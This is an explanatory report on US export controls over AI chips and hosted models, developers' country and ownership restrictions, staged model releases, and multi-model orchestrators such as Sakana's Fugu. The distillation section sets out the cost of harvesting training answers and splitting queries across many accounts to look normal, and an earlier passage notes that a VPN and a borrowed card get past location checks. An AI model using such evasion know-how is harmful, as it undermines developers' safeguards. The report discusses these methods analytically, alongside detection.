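An American developer might want to serve customers across Asia from Malaysia so that they get faster responses. If the developer buys servers for its own site, the exception for US companies applies. If it rents from a Malaysian operator that still has to buy the chips, the operator's supplier will probably need a license, and the developer may have to wait. The model's weights are no longer on the control list.

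The developer then has to check its customers. A Malaysian bank is not a problem, but the Kuala Lumpur office of a Chinese manufacturer counts as Chinese because of its parent. If all the developer's linked foreign sites together have fewer than 758 H100s, it can't exceed the threshold. With more chips, it has to estimate how much capacity customers that count as Chinese use. It could also send their requests to a data center in the United States, which the rule doesn't cover. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions that the president has recently talked about restricting data centers that American companies operate abroad, but it is unclear what policy might follow.

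In the second case, a Singaporean firm sells access to a model to the Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shanghai. The subsidiary counts as a D:5 company despite its address, because its ultimate parent is in a D:5 country. The need for a license therefore depends on where the model runs. If the firm passes requests to an American developer's servers in Oregon, no foreign data center is involved and section 744.24 does not apply, although the developer's own terms may forbid the sale. If the firm runs the model on 1,000 rented H100s in Singapore, it is providing a model to a D:5 company from a cluster of 15.8 million TPP. The data center clearly needs a license if the firm has set aside the whole cluster for the Shanghai group. Otherwise, the answer depends on the counting problem above. The firm may lose its lease if it won't tell the data center who its client is, because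 the data center needs that information to buy more chips.

The third case is a developer in Hangzhou that rents chips directly. If it rents 2,000 H100s in Johor, it has access to 31.7 million TPP, and the operator needs a license. If it rents only 700, it has access to 11.1 million, which is below the threshold. But an older BIS rule, section 744.23, also requires a license for chips exported "for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country. BIS now says that this includes chips for a data center where such a company uses more than half of the total computing power. If the site has only 1,000 H100s, the developer's 700 are 70 percent of the total, so the older rule applies even though the new one does not. If the site has 10,000, neither rule applies to the 700.

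The developer might instead rent 700 H100s from each of three operators whose data centers are not linked. This appears to stay within section 744.24, but training one large model this way would be awkward because the chips need to exchange data constantly. If the developer connected the data centers to work as a single system, the data centers would probably count as linked.

A Chinese company also has fewer alternatives to American chips than before. The same November rule made it harder to have a foreign foundry manufacture an AI chip the company designed, because in most cases the foundry now needs a license unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer. This also affects some companies with no Chinese connection. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and so need BIS's approval. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere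 could violate the EAR.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS has a better legal argument here than it had in its June letter to Anthropic. Nobody doubts that a chip is an item or that shipping one to Malaysia is an export, and BIS has long made licenses depend on what the recipient will do with an item. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". On this view, BIS is licensing the supply of chips to people who will use them in a certain way, not the rental of computing power.

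WilmerHale doubts that this covers everything in the rule. If a data center in Norway has owned its chips for two years and signs a Chinese customer, the only new thing is a service from one foreign company to another. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law, so it apparently thought it needed Congress to give it the power to control such services. The firm also notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift. BIS can answer that a change of end use already counts as an in-country transfer. That argument works fairly well for a new customer, but less well for a data center whose customers and chips have stayed the same since before the rule.

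The claim about the past is even weaker. BIS says that section 744.23 has always covered data centers whose main user is a company of concern, and that companies that violated it should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable", and National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing power supplied as a service. BIS also weakened its own claim in May 2025, when it described offshore training for Chinese companies as a red flag for military use. That description would be odd if BIS already considered such training illegal without a license in many cases.

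Still, BIS's reading has some basis. If a Malaysian company builds a data center to order for a Chinese company and rents all of it to that customer, the Malaysian company can fairly be said to have bought the chips for the Chinese one. The reading is hardest to defend near the 50 percent line, which a data center could cross because another tenant left. A company that reports itself now accepts BIS's interpretation, but if it stays silent, it risks a larger penalty if a court later agrees with BIS.

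The courts may not settle this soon. A challenger would face the same limits on judicial review as Legion did, and a foreign data center that depends on Nvidia chips has good reason not to sue the agency that licenses those chips. BIS has also given itself the power to extend the control through is-informed letters to individual companies.

The change is smaller for software. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position on cloud services but has not abandoned it. A developer that hosts its model in the United States can still cite the cloud opinions, even when it serves a foreign customer with a Chinese parent.

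## How developers decide which countries and customers to serve

Export law leaves American developers considerable freedom to choose their customers. After Lutnick withdrew the June 2026 controls and BIS removed model weights from the control list, a company that ran its model in the United States could sell access in most countries without a license, often even to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Anthropic refuses to sell to such subsidiaries as a matter of company policy, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved their strongest cybersecurity features for vetted customers.

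### Country lists, payment cards and locations

Anthropic keeps a list of supported countries, and its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow people to use Claude only in line with its policy on "the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports". The terms refer to the list without reproducing it, so Anthropic can drop a country without rewriting them. According to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services before it tightened its rules in September 2025. ChatGPT is not available in China either.

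The list restricts users by location, not citizenship. In mid-2025, Anthropic stated on its help pages that its chatbot, Claude, was only for people "physically located in one of our supported regions". A Chinese student in Paris can therefore use Claude, but a French tourist in Shanghai can't. The June letter to Anthropic would have excluded both, since neither is a US person.

Anthropic also keeps its apps out of app stores in unsupported regions. When users' cards were declined, it has told them to check that the billing address matches the card's country. These checks stop casual users, but not someone who hides their location with a virtual private network (VPN) and pays with a colleague's Singaporean card. They also don't show who employs the user or who owns the employer.

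### Who owns the customer

Chinese companies had been getting around Anthropic's country list through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic closed this route, at least on paper, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rule excludes organizations whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The Decoder called it the first policy of its kind at a major US AI company.

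Anthropic barred Chinese-owned entities because it worried that they would distill its models. It also argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) puts the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

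No export rule required any of this, and Anthropic's test can give the opposite result from the government's. Suppose a Shenzhen firm owns a software company organized under California law. The California company is not a foreign person under the EAR, so the June letter would not have stopped its American staff from using Fable 5, but Anthropic's ownership rule excludes the company. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is a foreign person under the EAR, but Anthropic's rules let her open a personal account.

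Some companies will be hard to classify. If a Chinese investor owns 45 percent of a company and appoints most of its directors, the company passes the numerical test, but the general wording about control should still exclude it. Ownership can also be indirect. If a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Singaporean holding company that owns 60 percent of a Malaysian retailer, multiplying the stakes gives 36 percent, but the Beijing company controls the retailer through a chain of majorities. Anthropic's announcement does not specify which calculation applies or how Anthropic finds out who owns a private firm.

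### Checking identity

A passport check would give developers some information that a user's payment card and location don't. One person would find it harder to open many accounts under invented names, and the developer would learn the user's nationality, which Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed the company to collect since June 2026.

Even passports would not have been enough to apply that letter exactly, because a Canadian with a green card and a Canadian on a work visa carry the same passport, but only the second is a foreign person. Anthropic would also have needed immigration papers from its users, most of whom want help with ordinary tasks such as writing an email or making a spreadsheet. A company that collects such documents has to keep them secure, and some users will refuse to provide them. Checking documents also doesn't show what a user does with the answers or whether he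 lends the account to someone else.

When the customer is a business, the developer would have to rely on it to check its own users.

### Sales through other companies

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud provider or use it inside another company's product. Anthropic extends its country list to them by contract. Its March 2024 terms for Google's cloud already required that customers and their users "only use the Services in the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern direct API sales, impose the same duty. A Berlin company that builds Claude into its accounting software is therefore responsible for ensuring that its own users are in supported countries.

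The ownership rule also applies to customers who buy through third-party clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The cloud provider may know more about these buyers than Anthropic does, because it holds their account and payment records.

The more intermediaries there are between Anthropic and a user, the more the restriction depends on other people's honesty. The Berlin company may not know that a Chinese group owns one of its small clients. In its terms for schools, Anthropic requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, which at least gives it a way to ask. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid reselling the service, but a reseller who shares one account among many people is already ignoring those terms.

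### Measures against distillation

The consumer terms prohibit using Claude to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". They also forbid scraping, as well as automated use without an API key or other permission. The wording about training is so broad that it might cover a hospital's small model for sorting mail, even though that model would hardly compete with Claude. The 2024 terms for Google's cloud were narrower. They prohibited training competing models without Anthropic's approval, and helping anyone else to do it.

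A contract will not deter a laboratory that signs up under false names, and neither will the price. Suppose it wants a million answers to train on, with 300 tokens in each question and 1,000 in each answer. At the prices OpenAI announced for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ($5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens), the cost is

300 × $5 + 1,000 × $30 = $31,500

That is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If the laboratory spreads the questions over 500 accounts, it sends only 2,000 from each, which is normal for a business.

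To detect distillation, a developer has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar prompts. OpenAI reviews accounts across several conversations to detect cyber and biological misuse, and a similar review could help against distillation. But it would also produce false alarms, for instance when an honest company tests a model on a large set of questions before buying, and the developer would have to examine data that business customers often want kept private. Country and ownership rules help mainly by making it harder for a laboratory attempting distillation to get accounts.

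### Different access for different customers

Developers also decide how much of a model's capability each customer can use. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. The restricted tier wasn't only for Americans. Anthropic has announced an expansion of Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

OpenAI introduced a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and by May the program had three levels of access. The Machine Herald (2026), citing The Decoder, describes a public level with standard restrictions, a middle level with looser filters for defensive work, and a top level with a special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as "fear-based marketing".

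This approach suits cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. A bank's security team and a criminal gang may both want to know whether a program has an exploitable flaw, so a filter that checks only the question has to block both or allow both. A developer that has vetted the bank can give it looser filters. But the developer then has to trust everyone inside the bank, and anyone who steals an employee's login gets the looser filters too.

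### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released Sol and two cheaper, less capable models, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners. Two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), had asked it to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

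Sol's cyberattack skills gave the government reason to pay attention to it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the model was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of those skills, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. Officials hoped that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments got the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

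There is no sign that the government legally required any of this. Fortune (2026) reports that it had ordered Anthropic to get a license but only made a request of OpenAI, which described its own case as voluntary, so TechSpot's word "directive" is misleading. Still, two of Anthropic's models were offline when Altman told his staff about the request on 24 June, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer doubt that reviews are truly voluntary when export controls may follow. The Information reports that Altman justified complying as the best path to a wide release as soon as possible.

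OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that government control over access should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and others. But in the same announcement, OpenAI cited its own uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so it might have chosen some of the caution itself. It also chose the safeguards. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withhold it if the larger model classifies the answer as unacceptable.

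It is unclear who wanted to hold back all three models. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, an earlier model, at half the price. The best security reason for holding back Terra is that, like Sol and Luna, it showed strong gains on ExploitGym, another test of hacking skills, when it had more time to reason.

Accounts also differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. TechSpot reports that the administration approved customers case by case, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes around 20 organizations as "government-approved". A company that wants access can argue its case to OpenAI if OpenAI merely informs the government, but if the government decides, the company faces an official veto with no published criteria or license application.

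An informal request can also cover people an export control can't. Lutnick's letter legally restricted only foreign persons, and Americans lost access as a side effect. The request to OpenAI directly kept GPT-5.6 from most Americans. BIS could not have ordered that under its export powers, but a company may agree to it.

### What the restrictions cost customers

A company that builds a product on someone else's model bears much of the risk that the model will become unavailable. Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to suspend the service "at any time without notice" and list legal requirements as one possible reason. The same terms limit Anthropic's total liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is more. The commercial terms of June 2025, as recorded by ConductAtlas, exclude liability for any losses from a service suspension.

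A software company may promise its own clients much more. A guarantee that its product will work 99.9 percent of the time allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. An interruption like the one in June would exceed that limit many times over, and the company could not recover its losses from Anthropic under those terms. It can protect itself by excluding government orders from its guarantee or by keeping a second model ready. For this reason, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to review their supplier contracts and contingency plans.

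A product needs a second model if it has to work in countries the first model's developer won't serve. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen his company's AI for iPhones in China. A smaller company that did the same would have to test two models that make different errors and refuse different requests, and every new feature would have to work with both.

### Promoting American AI abroad

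The government has been promoting American AI abroad while restricting some models. Trump's order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration runs. The department invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The program excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

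The Commerce Department received 78 applications during the application window of 1 April to 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, the department approved a first set of 33 groups. By then, it had renamed the program American SI Exports, evidently to match the September order on terminology that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

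American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) lists the other benefits of selection as priority in talks between governments, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Selection does not include a contract with any buyer. A second route was due to open on 30 November for companies that have a particular deal in mind and need only some of the layers.

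Faster reviews should help most with chips. Because BIS no longer lists model weights as a controlled item, a group that sells a package to a Brazilian ministry may need a license for the servers but not for the model. None of the benefits the department describes would protect the ministry if the U.S. government later cut off foreign access to the model.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the administration should use the AI Exports Program as economic statecraft, not simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Their article appeared on 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The letter gave foreign buyers a reason to want a government commitment not to cut them off, which companies cannot offer on their own.

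### How one government does both

Officials present the program as a way to serve friendly countries. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt said that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". In April, the agency quoted him referring to "trusted partners". According to the July statement, the packages must also align with national security and foreign policy. On this account, the government does not contradict itself by promoting American AI to its friends while withholding it from its adversaries.

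On 16 November, the department named the 33 groups and news broke of the BIS rule on foreign data centers, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report. The first measure helps American companies sell their products abroad, while the BIS rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting those products.

But it doesn't describe June, when the government cut off Canadians and Germans along with everyone else. Timing explains that episode better. The government wanted to delay models whose hacking abilities it had only begun to assess, while the program promotes packages it has had months to review. A buyer could tolerate waiting a few weeks for a new model, but losing one already in use, as Anthropic's customers did, is much worse.

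Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic and also decides which packages to approve, so rivalry between departments can't explain the contradiction either. He consults the director of OSTP, among others, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, and OSTP was one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

In November, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name OpenAI and Anthropic among more than two dozen "national champions". Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* lists much the same benefits as those of the exports program, so this may be another name for that program, although Stan treats it as a separate, future announcement. Either way, the government was planning to help Anthropic sell abroad five months after taking the company's best models off the market.

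## Products that combine models from several developers

A company that builds a product on one developer's model can lose the product if the developer or the US government withdraws that model, as customers of Fable 5 found in June 2026. It can spread the risk by combining models from several developers. How well this works depends on whether the method of combining them needs a copy of each model's weights or only an API account.

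### Merging, routing and workflows

Merging turns several models into one by doing arithmetic on their weights. The simplest version averages each pair of corresponding weights:

merged weight = a × (weight in model 1) + (1 − a) × (weight in model 2)

A company might fine-tune one copy of an open model on Japanese text and another on mathematics, then merge them by averaging their weights equally, hoping to get a model that is good at both. This requires the weights of both models, and usually a shared architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) therefore describes merging as unsuitable for the closed models that make up much of the state of the art. Methods that join layers from different models instead of averaging weights also need access to the models' internals.

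Routing and workflows need only hosted access to the models. A router reads each request and sends it to one model. A workflow divides a request into steps, gives the steps to different models and passes results between them. A program or model that does either is called an orchestrator. The models it may call are its "workers", and together they form its model pool.

A merged model is the hardest to interrupt because the company runs it on its own or rented servers, where neither a developer nor the Commerce Department can switch it off remotely. The published weights it was made from are also outside the EAR. The company still has to follow the original models' licenses. If it rents chips abroad and serves Chinese-owned customers, the November 2026 data-center rule may also apply.

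A router loses access to a worker model if the model's developer withdraws it, stops serving the router's country or receives a letter like the one to Anthropic. The router can send the affected requests to the next-best model, so the product gets worse but keeps running. A workflow is more vulnerable to such a loss because a single request may depend on three developers at once. A workflow can also send one model's answer to a model in another country, and that transfer may itself need a license if the answer contains controlled technology.

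### How Fugu chooses a model

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released an orchestrator called Fugu on 22 June 2026, while the controls on Fable 5 were in force. Sakana had earlier tried merging models, but *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* calls orchestration the company's most successful approach yet. Sakana sells a faster version, also called Fugu, which is a router, and Fugu-Ultra, which writes workflows. Customers send requests to either version as if it were a single model.

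Fugu is based on Trinity, an earlier Sakana system that picked a model for each turn and gave it the role of thinker, worker or verifier. Fugu drops the roles to save time. It uses a small language model to choose among its worker models. As the small model reads a request, it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the request. An added component, the selection head, turns this list into one score per worker model, and Fugu uses the scores to pick one. This takes little time because the small model doesn't have to write any text.

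Sakana changed very little of the small model itself. It decomposed some of the weight matrices and trained only their singular values, which set how much each component contributes to the matrix. A 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 16 million entries but only 4,000 singular values.

In the first stage of training, Sakana collected questions with checkable answers in coding, mathematics and other fields, and ran every worker on each question several times. It averaged each worker's rewards and converted the averages into target probabilities with a softmax function:

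target for worker j = exp(average reward of j ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(average reward ÷ τ) over all workers

The temperature, τ, determines how strongly the targets favor the best worker. If three workers average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on a question and τ = 0.1, their targets are about 73, 27 and 0.2 percent. Sakana then trained Fugu to reproduce the targets as closely as possible.

If Sakana had trained Fugu only to name the best worker, Fugu would have learned nothing about the second one, which is nearly as good. That information is useful if the best worker becomes unavailable. In this example, Fugu could then choose the second worker, which scores clearly higher than the third.

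A worker that answers single questions well may be less reliable when it has to edit files and react to error messages over many turns. Sakana therefore tuned Fugu further on complete tasks from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, with a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing. It used sep-CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that makes many versions of Fugu with slightly different trainable parameters and runs each version on the tasks. The next round starts from a weighted average of the most successful versions. This method needs only the final result of each task, so Sakana didn't have to label the right worker for every turn.

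Fugu can switch models during a task. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Sakana AI saw it alternate between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, calling Opus at critical debugging points.

### How Fugu-Ultra plans its workflows

Fugu-Ultra builds on Conductor, another earlier Sakana system. It is a language model that writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step consists of a subtask in ordinary language, the worker assigned to it, and an access list of the earlier results that the worker may read. For a question about the computer game Heroes of Might and Magic III, Fugu-Ultra wrote a plan of this form:

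| Step | Subtask | Worker | Access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer the question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| 2 | Answer the question independently | GPT-5.5 | None |
| 3 | Combine the two attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Steps 1 and 2 |

In the first attempts, Google's Gemini assumed an incorrect statistic and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule of the game. In the last step, Gemini identified what was right in each attempt and gave the correct answer.

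Sakana trained Fugu-Ultra with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several plans for the same question. A plan earned 0 if the software could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. If four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. The correct plan is about 1.4 standard deviations above average and the unreadable one about 1.4 below, so training makes plans like the correct one more likely and plans like the unreadable one less likely.

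The access lists also keep workers from influencing each other too early. If the later workers could all see what the first one did, they would tend to follow it, a problem Sakana calls "orchestration collapse". In one software repair task, Opus 4.8 traced a bug deep into the server code and got stuck. GPT-5.5 started from scratch and found the cause in the client, and Opus then fixed it.

Fugu-Ultra can choose a different model to write the final answer to each question. Sakana contrasts this with systems such as Fusion, from the model marketplace OpenRouter, in which the same model always writes the final answer. If government restrictions on hosted access cause that model to be withdrawn, every request to such a system fails.

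### Benchmark results and users' tests

Sakana tested both versions on eleven benchmarks against three of their workers. These are seven of the results:

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 |
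| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 |
| MRCRv2 (retrieval from long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 |

On the full set, Fugu-Ultra scored higher than the best of the three worker models on seven benchmarks, tied on one and scored lower on three. Its advantage was largest in programming. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was only 0.2 points ahead of Opus.

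The faster Fugu scored 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, even though its pool contained Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2 alone. Sending every request to Opus might therefore have raised its score by ten points. The comparison isn't exact, because Sakana took the scores for the pool's models from their developers, who may have used different supporting software. The same problem affects Fugu-Ultra's 4.5-point lead. OpenAI also later found that some SWE-Bench Pro tasks were faulty, which makes small differences in scores harder to interpret.

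In another test, AutoResearch, an AI system repeatedly edits a program that trains a small language model and keeps the changes that help. The trained model is scored in bits per byte, and a lower score means it predicts text better. After 123 experiments in each of three runs, Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the best single model averaged 0.9781. This is effectively a tie, because the difference of 0.0007 is smaller than the standard deviation of either system's results (0.0019 and 0.0011). Sakana nevertheless presents the result as evidence that orchestration can beat any individual model.

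Sakana got a clearer result with 25 classical Japanese letters, whose writers had scattered the characters across the page. The systems had to write programs that recovered the reading order. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with an expert's reading, Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776 and the best single model 0.642.

Independent users were less impressed, though their tests were few and informal. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow", taking 30 minutes for his usual coding tests, according to Business Standard's *Japan's Sakana AI says Fugu Ultra matches Mythos on certain benchmarks*. He also wrote that it "does not match Fable in real use", contrary to Sakana's claim that it matches Fable 5. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collects other early tests. One user needed seven or eight rounds of corrections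 before a game would run. Another had Fugu-Ultra and Opus 4.8 build the same game and preferred Opus's version, although Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, compared with 22 minutes and $7.32 for Fugu-Ultra. Several users praised Fugu's code reviews.

Some critics also objected to ranking an orchestrator alongside single models. ETV Bharat's *Japanese AI Startup's Fugu Matches Anthropic's Fable & Mythos* (2026) describes a Reddit debate on this question. The distinction matters to customers worried about losing access, because Fugu depends on several developers as well as on Sakana, but not to those who only want good answers.

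### "Without the risk of export controls"

In its June launch post, *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI promises frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". The company cites the order against Anthropic as proof that access can disappear overnight, and says Fugu "dynamically routes around the disruption" if a provider restricts access.

The order did not affect Fugu, because neither Fable 5 nor the Mythos models were in its pool. But this doesn't show that Fugu would keep working if a model it does use were restricted. The three workers Sakana named, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are closed American models that it can reach only through hosted access, the kind of access the June letter restricted. Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that led to the order, so a similar letter about either model is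 plausible.

Sakana is a Japanese company and therefore a foreign person under the EAR. If Commerce required a license for foreign access to Opus 4.8, Anthropic would need one to serve Sakana, even when Sakana's customer was American. An American company could then lose access to Opus through Fugu but still be allowed to buy it directly from Anthropic.

If Opus 4.8 became unavailable, the best remaining named worker on SWE-Bench Pro would be GPT-5.5, with 58.6. Fugu-Ultra scored about 6.5 percent more than its best worker. If it kept the same relative advantage without Opus, it would score

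1.065 × 58.6 ≈ 62.4

That is about 11 points less than before and 7 points less than Opus alone. The true figure could be lower, because some of Fugu-Ultra's advantage came from having Opus and GPT-5.5 check each other's work. It could be higher if Sakana has a good programming model among the workers it doesn't name. On Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.5 was already the best worker, the loss would probably be smaller.

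How quickly Fugu could adapt to losing a model depends on the version. Sakana's technical report says users can exclude models from a pool without retraining. But according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, the product page as of July 2026, only the faster version allows this, since Fugu-Ultra "relies on the full agent pool". When a new model comes out, Sakana expects to take about two weeks to train and test updated versions of Fugu. Removing a model might take less time, but two weeks would have been most of the 18 days that the June controls lasted.

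Pooling is a better hedge against some risks than others. Suppose each of three developers has a 5 percent chance of cutting off a customer in a given year, and these chances are independent. A product that can run on any one of the three fails only if all of them withdraw:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one chance in 8,000

A product that needs all three fails if any of them withdraws:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.14, or 14 percent

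This makes the product almost three times as likely to fail as one built on a single model. The models fail roughly independently if the cause is a technical fault or a commercial dispute. But all three developers are subject to the same export rules, and BIS could send them letters on the same day. A pool of American hosted models therefore protects well against a bad decision by Anthropic, but much less well against one by the Commerce Department.

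If Fugu-Ultra really matched Fable 5, such letters could become more likely. Officials who restrict one model for its hacking abilities would achieve little if a foreign company could get the same abilities by combining three unrestricted ones. They would find it easier to restrict the American models that do the work than the small Japanese model that directs them. Given Mollick's test, though, officials may see no reason to restrict those American models.

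### What changed in September 2026

Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (11 September 2026) announced a stronger hedge, Fugu Max. This orchestrator has the company's largest pool of open-weight and specialized models, including Nvidia's Nemotron family. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Fugu Ultra v2. Sakana reports that Fugu Max got the best overall score on six benchmarks among models in a similar price range.

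The Nemotron models are American, but their weights are public. Once Sakana has downloaded them, it can run them on servers in Japan regardless of what Nvidia or Commerce later decides. Sakana did not have this protection with the hosted models in the June pool.

Sakana describes the model pool of Fugu Ultra v2 as "open and specialized models" and says the system doesn't rely on individual proprietary frontier models. But it names only Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as absent from the pool, so the pool could still include other closed models from the same developers. The June order doesn't explain the absence of Fable 5, because that model had been back on sale for almost two months when Sakana finished training v2 on data up to 28 August.

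Sakana AI reports that Fugu Ultra v2 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of which is Sakana's own. On Chartography, which tests chart reading, v2 scored 48.3 and Fable 5 scored 29.5. But to support the claim of independence, Sakana would have to show how v2 performs when its pool contains only models whose weights Sakana holds.

Sakana has since moved further in this direction. In November, it released Namazu Small, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model that it built by training Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Nano further, according to Sutter's *Sakana AI Releases Namazu Small*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* reports that Nvidia plans to release a larger open model in 2027. An orchestrator can fall back on models like these. Running them still requires chips, so BIS's chip rules matter even if nobody can withdraw the weights.

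### Working out which models a customer can use

An orchestrator's operator can determine a customer's pool by making four lists and keeping only the models that appear on all of them (∩ stands for this overlap):

usable pool = allowed by law ∩ allowed by the developer's terms ∩ hosted in a suitable place ∩ allowed by the customer's own rules

Suppose a Tokyo company runs an orchestrator with five models in December 2026. Models A, B and C are closed American models. A and B run in the United States, and C runs in a large Japanese data center. The developer of A refuses Chinese-owned customers wherever they operate, as Anthropic does, while the developers of B and C restrict customers only by country. D is an American open-weight model, and E is a Chinese open-weight model. The company runs both on the same 600 H100 chips in Tokyo.

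One customer is a hospital in Osaka that must keep patient records in Japan and has decided not to use Chinese models. The other customer, the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company, has no such rules and is not on the Entity List.

| Model | Osaka hospital | Singapore subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| A | No: records would leave Japan | No: the developer refuses Chinese-owned customers |
| B | No: records would leave Japan | Yes |
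| C | Yes | No: the data center may need a license |
| D | Yes | Yes |
| E | No: the hospital excludes Chinese models | Yes |

The hospital can use C and D, and the subsidiary can use B, D and E. The subsidiary can't safely use C, because BIS might count all the data center's chips toward the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. The 600 H100s in Tokyo have only about 9.5 million, so D and E stay below the threshold however BIS counts. (Chinese models can bring other legal risks, which the operator would have to check separately.)

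If the operator wants a single fixed pool for both customers, as Fugu-Ultra has, the pool can contain only D. The operator can serve them much better by using a different pool for each customer, as the faster Fugu does. The orchestrator then has to work well with every combination of models it offers, and the operator has to test each one.

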